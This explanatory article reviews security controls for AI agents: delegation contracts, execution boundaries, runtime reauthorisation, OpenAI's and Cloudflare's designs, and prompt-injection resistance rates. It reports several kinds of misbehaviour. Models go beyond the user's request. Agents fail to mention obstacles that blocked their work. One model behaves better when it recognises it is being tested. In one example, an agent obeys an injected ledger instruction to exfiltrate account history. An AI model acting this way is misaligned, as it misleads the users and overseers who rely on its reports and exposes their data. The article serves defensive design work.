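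Tallam built the core of the policy engine, which narrowed authority correctly in every trial and made each decision in less than ten microseconds. But Tallam argues for the architecture's four main security properties without formally proving them, and hasn't yet tested the complete system on a live-agent benchmark.

Bhatia and Neuman distinguish the established ideas from their new versions for AI agents. Separating decisions from enforcement and keeping both outside the program being controlled are settled ideas that have been used for decades. The versions for AI agents mostly appeared in the past year, share a design and lack independent validation. The age of the ideas is a reason to trust the underlying mechanisms, but it doesn't validate the new parts, such as turning a sentence into a contract or a click into a payment request. The slow uptake of Macaroons is a less encouraging precedent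 for adoption.

### Whether better models will be enough

If models stopped following injected instructions and made far fewer mistakes, many of these controls would be hard to justify. Models are improving quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol and, in realistic browsing and office settings, significantly less likely to take harmful actions such as making unauthorised transactions or losing data.

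OpenAI's October 2026 figures for GPT-6 Sol are 99.99% robustness to direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% to indirect injection, as Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports. Indirect injection arrives in content the agent reads, so it matters more for a computer-use agent. Suppose a model resists each attempt with probability *p* and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

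1 − *p*ⁿ.

At a resistance rate of 97.13%, the chance that at least one attack succeeds reaches about 50% after 24 attempts and 95% after 100. With permission checks switched off, Anthropic's latest models resisted 99.91% of attempts, and at that rate the chance is only about 9% after 100. The two rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the companies. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, which real ones aren't. Most web pages contain no attack, and repeating a failed one may achieve nothing, but an attacker who learns from failures will do better than the average. Still, a success rate that sounds negligible for one user may not be negligible for a product with millions of users.

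Progress has also been uneven across behaviours. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's request in coding tasks, although the rates stayed low. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, which could mislead a user who relies on the agent's own account of whether it paid the bill.

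In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, Mowshowitz (2026) points out further setbacks. Both models were initially less resistant to jailbreaks, so OpenAI adjusted what they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better under test than in use, its scores will overstate its safety, and Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

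Better models are still worthwhile. An agent as resistant as Anthropic's latest may need little extra protection when it compares hotel prices without access to any accounts. Better models also make structural controls more practical, because they write better plans and policies. But a new model changes the risk, so someone has to measure it again, while the rule about the supplier's account works as before. Even a model that never follows a hostile instruction can click the wrong item if a list changes order just before the click.

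### When a correct refusal strands the user

Bhatia and Neuman mainly object that security researchers judge whether a refusal was correct and ignore what happens to the user afterwards. In their example, a user asks an assistant to secure a rental apartment. The assistant is allowed to pay a holding deposit up to a set limit and send the required documents. It pays the deposit first because that takes the apartment off the market, but the user forfeits the deposit if the application isn't finished.

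After the assistant pays the deposit, the letting agency's agent demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification. Security software correctly detects that sharing these would exceed the assistant's permissions and ends the task. The user's data is safe, but the deposit is lost, the application is incomplete and the user has only an error message. A person dealing with the agency could have negotiated, complained to someone senior, or decided that the apartment was worth the loss of privacy.

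One remedy is to give the user a decision before the software abandons a task that has an irreversible cost. Ordinary security logs suit investigators who look back months later, so Bhatia and Neuman want a short summary of what the agent has completed, undone, left pending and can't reverse. For the apartment, it might read:

```
COMPLETED:         holding deposit paid
UNDONE:            nothing
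PENDING:           application documents
REFUSED:           full bank history and biometric ID
CAN'T BE REVERSED: you lose the deposit if you don't apply

[ Ask the agency to accept less ]   [ Contact the agency myself ]
[ Send what it asks for ]           [ Stop and lose the deposit ]
```

Another remedy uses sagas, a database technique from 1987 that pairs each step of a process with an action to undo or compensate for it. Agent systems that use sagas keep the compensating actions in the workflow plan, but the letting agency's agent receives only the access token. Bhatia and Neuman would therefore put the compensation in the token, so that permission to reserve money, for example, comes with permission and instructions to release it. They note that Macaroons and the other main token formats do not record compensating actions.

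Their remaining proposals deal with the side effects of these changes. Suppose the user's assistant sends the agency's agent an estimate of how well an action fits the user's intent. The agency can't check the estimate without the conversation behind it, and sending that conversation would expose private data. They propose that the assistant send a protected summary of the evidence, if someone can design one, or leave out the estimate. Easy recovery may also tempt developers to weaken their initial checks, though Bhatia and Neuman call this a hypothesis that nobody has measured in agent systems. To counter it, they propose that every reversal permanently lower the reputation of the agent that caused it, even if no harm remained.

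The objection is a good one, but the remedies are untested and help least in the case that motivates them. No compensating action can return a forfeited deposit, so only the summary is useful there, and by the time the user reads it and has to decide, refusing is already expensive. A dishonest agency could exploit this by taking the deposit and then making unreasonable demands. A better contract would require the agency to list the documents it needs before the assistant pays anything. Bhatia and Neuman also leave open what happens if the user is asleep or offline when the summary arrives.

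### Hijacked agents, mistaken agents and malicious users

An agent may do harm because someone attacks it, because it makes a mistake, or because its own user wants it to. The controls help to different degrees in each case, but arguments about these principles often treat every harmful action as an attack on the agent.

| | Agent hijacked by an outsider | Agent makes a mistake | User intends harm |
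|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation contract | Refuses actions outside the terms | Does the same, but allows errors within the terms | Helps little if the user writes the terms |
| Execution boundary | Limits what the attacker can reach | Limits the damage, and may hold changes for review | Enforces limits set by an employer or service |
| Runtime reauthorisation | Stops altered requests and lost approvals | Catches facts that have changed | Requires someone other than the user to approve |

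Protection against mistakes may matter most in everyday use. Zhong and colleagues collected public reports about coding agents and files, in which wrong actions by the model outnumbered prompt injections by about six to one. Fixing a plan before the agent reads untrusted content does little to prevent such mistakes, because the planner can write a bad plan from a legitimate request. Holding file changes for review helps regardless of what caused the bad change.

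A delegation contract is meant to protect the user, so it doesn't help when the user is malicious. An employee stealing from a company could write terms that name a private account as the payee, then approve the payment again when asked. The employer needs limits that the employee can't change. In Cloudflare's design, software gives a task only the permissions that both its approved template and the requester's own authority allow, then applies the data owner's rules. The employer could also require a second person to approve large payments.

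None of this stops users from misusing their own legitimate authority, such as by sending fraudulent messages from their own email accounts. Preventing that depends on the model refusing to help or the email service detecting abuse, so it matters much more here than in the invoice task if the model becomes easier to jailbreak.

### What OpenAI and Cloudflare recommend

These ideas now appear outside research papers. OpenAI published its enterprise guide in August 2026, and Cloudflare's Agent Access Model covers much of the same material in more technical detail.

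| | OpenAI's guide | Cloudflare's model |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation contract | A task token states the purpose and scope, and the agent exchanges it for short-lived credentials | A person approves a template for each kind of task, and software sets a limit for each run |
| Execution boundary | Controls near the affected system, with limits on files, processes and the network | Separate checks on tool calls and outgoing connections |
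| Runtime reauthorisation | Sensitive actions need a new grant or stronger approval | Software checks every action against the limit and what the run has already read |
| If the task needs more authority | Pause and request a policy decision or approval | Start a newly authorised task |

The last row shows the clearest disagreement. OpenAI allows an approval to widen a running task, which makes it easier to finish unexpected work but lets an attacker try to persuade the approver. Cloudflare lets nobody widen a running task, and a person may approve a risky action only if it was within the original limit. This is safer against a hostile email, but it could leave the apartment hunter stuck unless starting a new task is quick.

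OpenAI's guide also allows a model to review an agent's actions, as Auto-review does, but says such advisory checks should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically.

The most distinctive part of Cloudflare's design is the Trust Ratchet, which removes permissions as the agent reads sensitive data. If *C_k* is the set of things a run may do after *k* such events, then

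*C_{k+1}* ⊆ *C_k*.

Silverlock illustrates it with an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers each night and posts a summary to the finance team. At the start, the agent also has permission to contact the processor's support desk. When the agent requests the report, the software holds back the response, removes the agent's access to the processor and the support desk, and delivers the report only after every checkpoint has confirmed the change. A ledger entry the agent reads later contains an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, but it no longer has permission. It can't hide the data in its summary either, because the summary has a fixed format with status and totals but no free text.

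Both documents describe designs but report no tests of how much protection those designs provide. OpenAI's guide gives no attack rates or task completion figures, and Silverlock calls Cloudflare's model a reference architecture. The nearest evidence for the ratchet is probably Muruaga's experiment with forbidden combinations of actions. Its success depended on choosing the list of combinations well, and the ratchet would depend just as much on someone classifying the data correctly.

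Silverlock acknowledges the design's limits. Data can still leak through an approved destination that an attacker has taken over, a summary format that allows too much, or any path that bypasses the checks. The guarantee also requires the shared control software to refuse everything when it fails.

A harder problem arises when several people share one agent. Suppose Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not. The agent summarises a discussion using a source that only Alice can open, and Bob then asks about the discussion. Answering from that source would leak the figures, but limiting the agent to what both may see would make it much less useful to Alice. Each piece of information would need to keep a label listing who may receive it, through every summary and stored answer, and Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that does this from start to finish.
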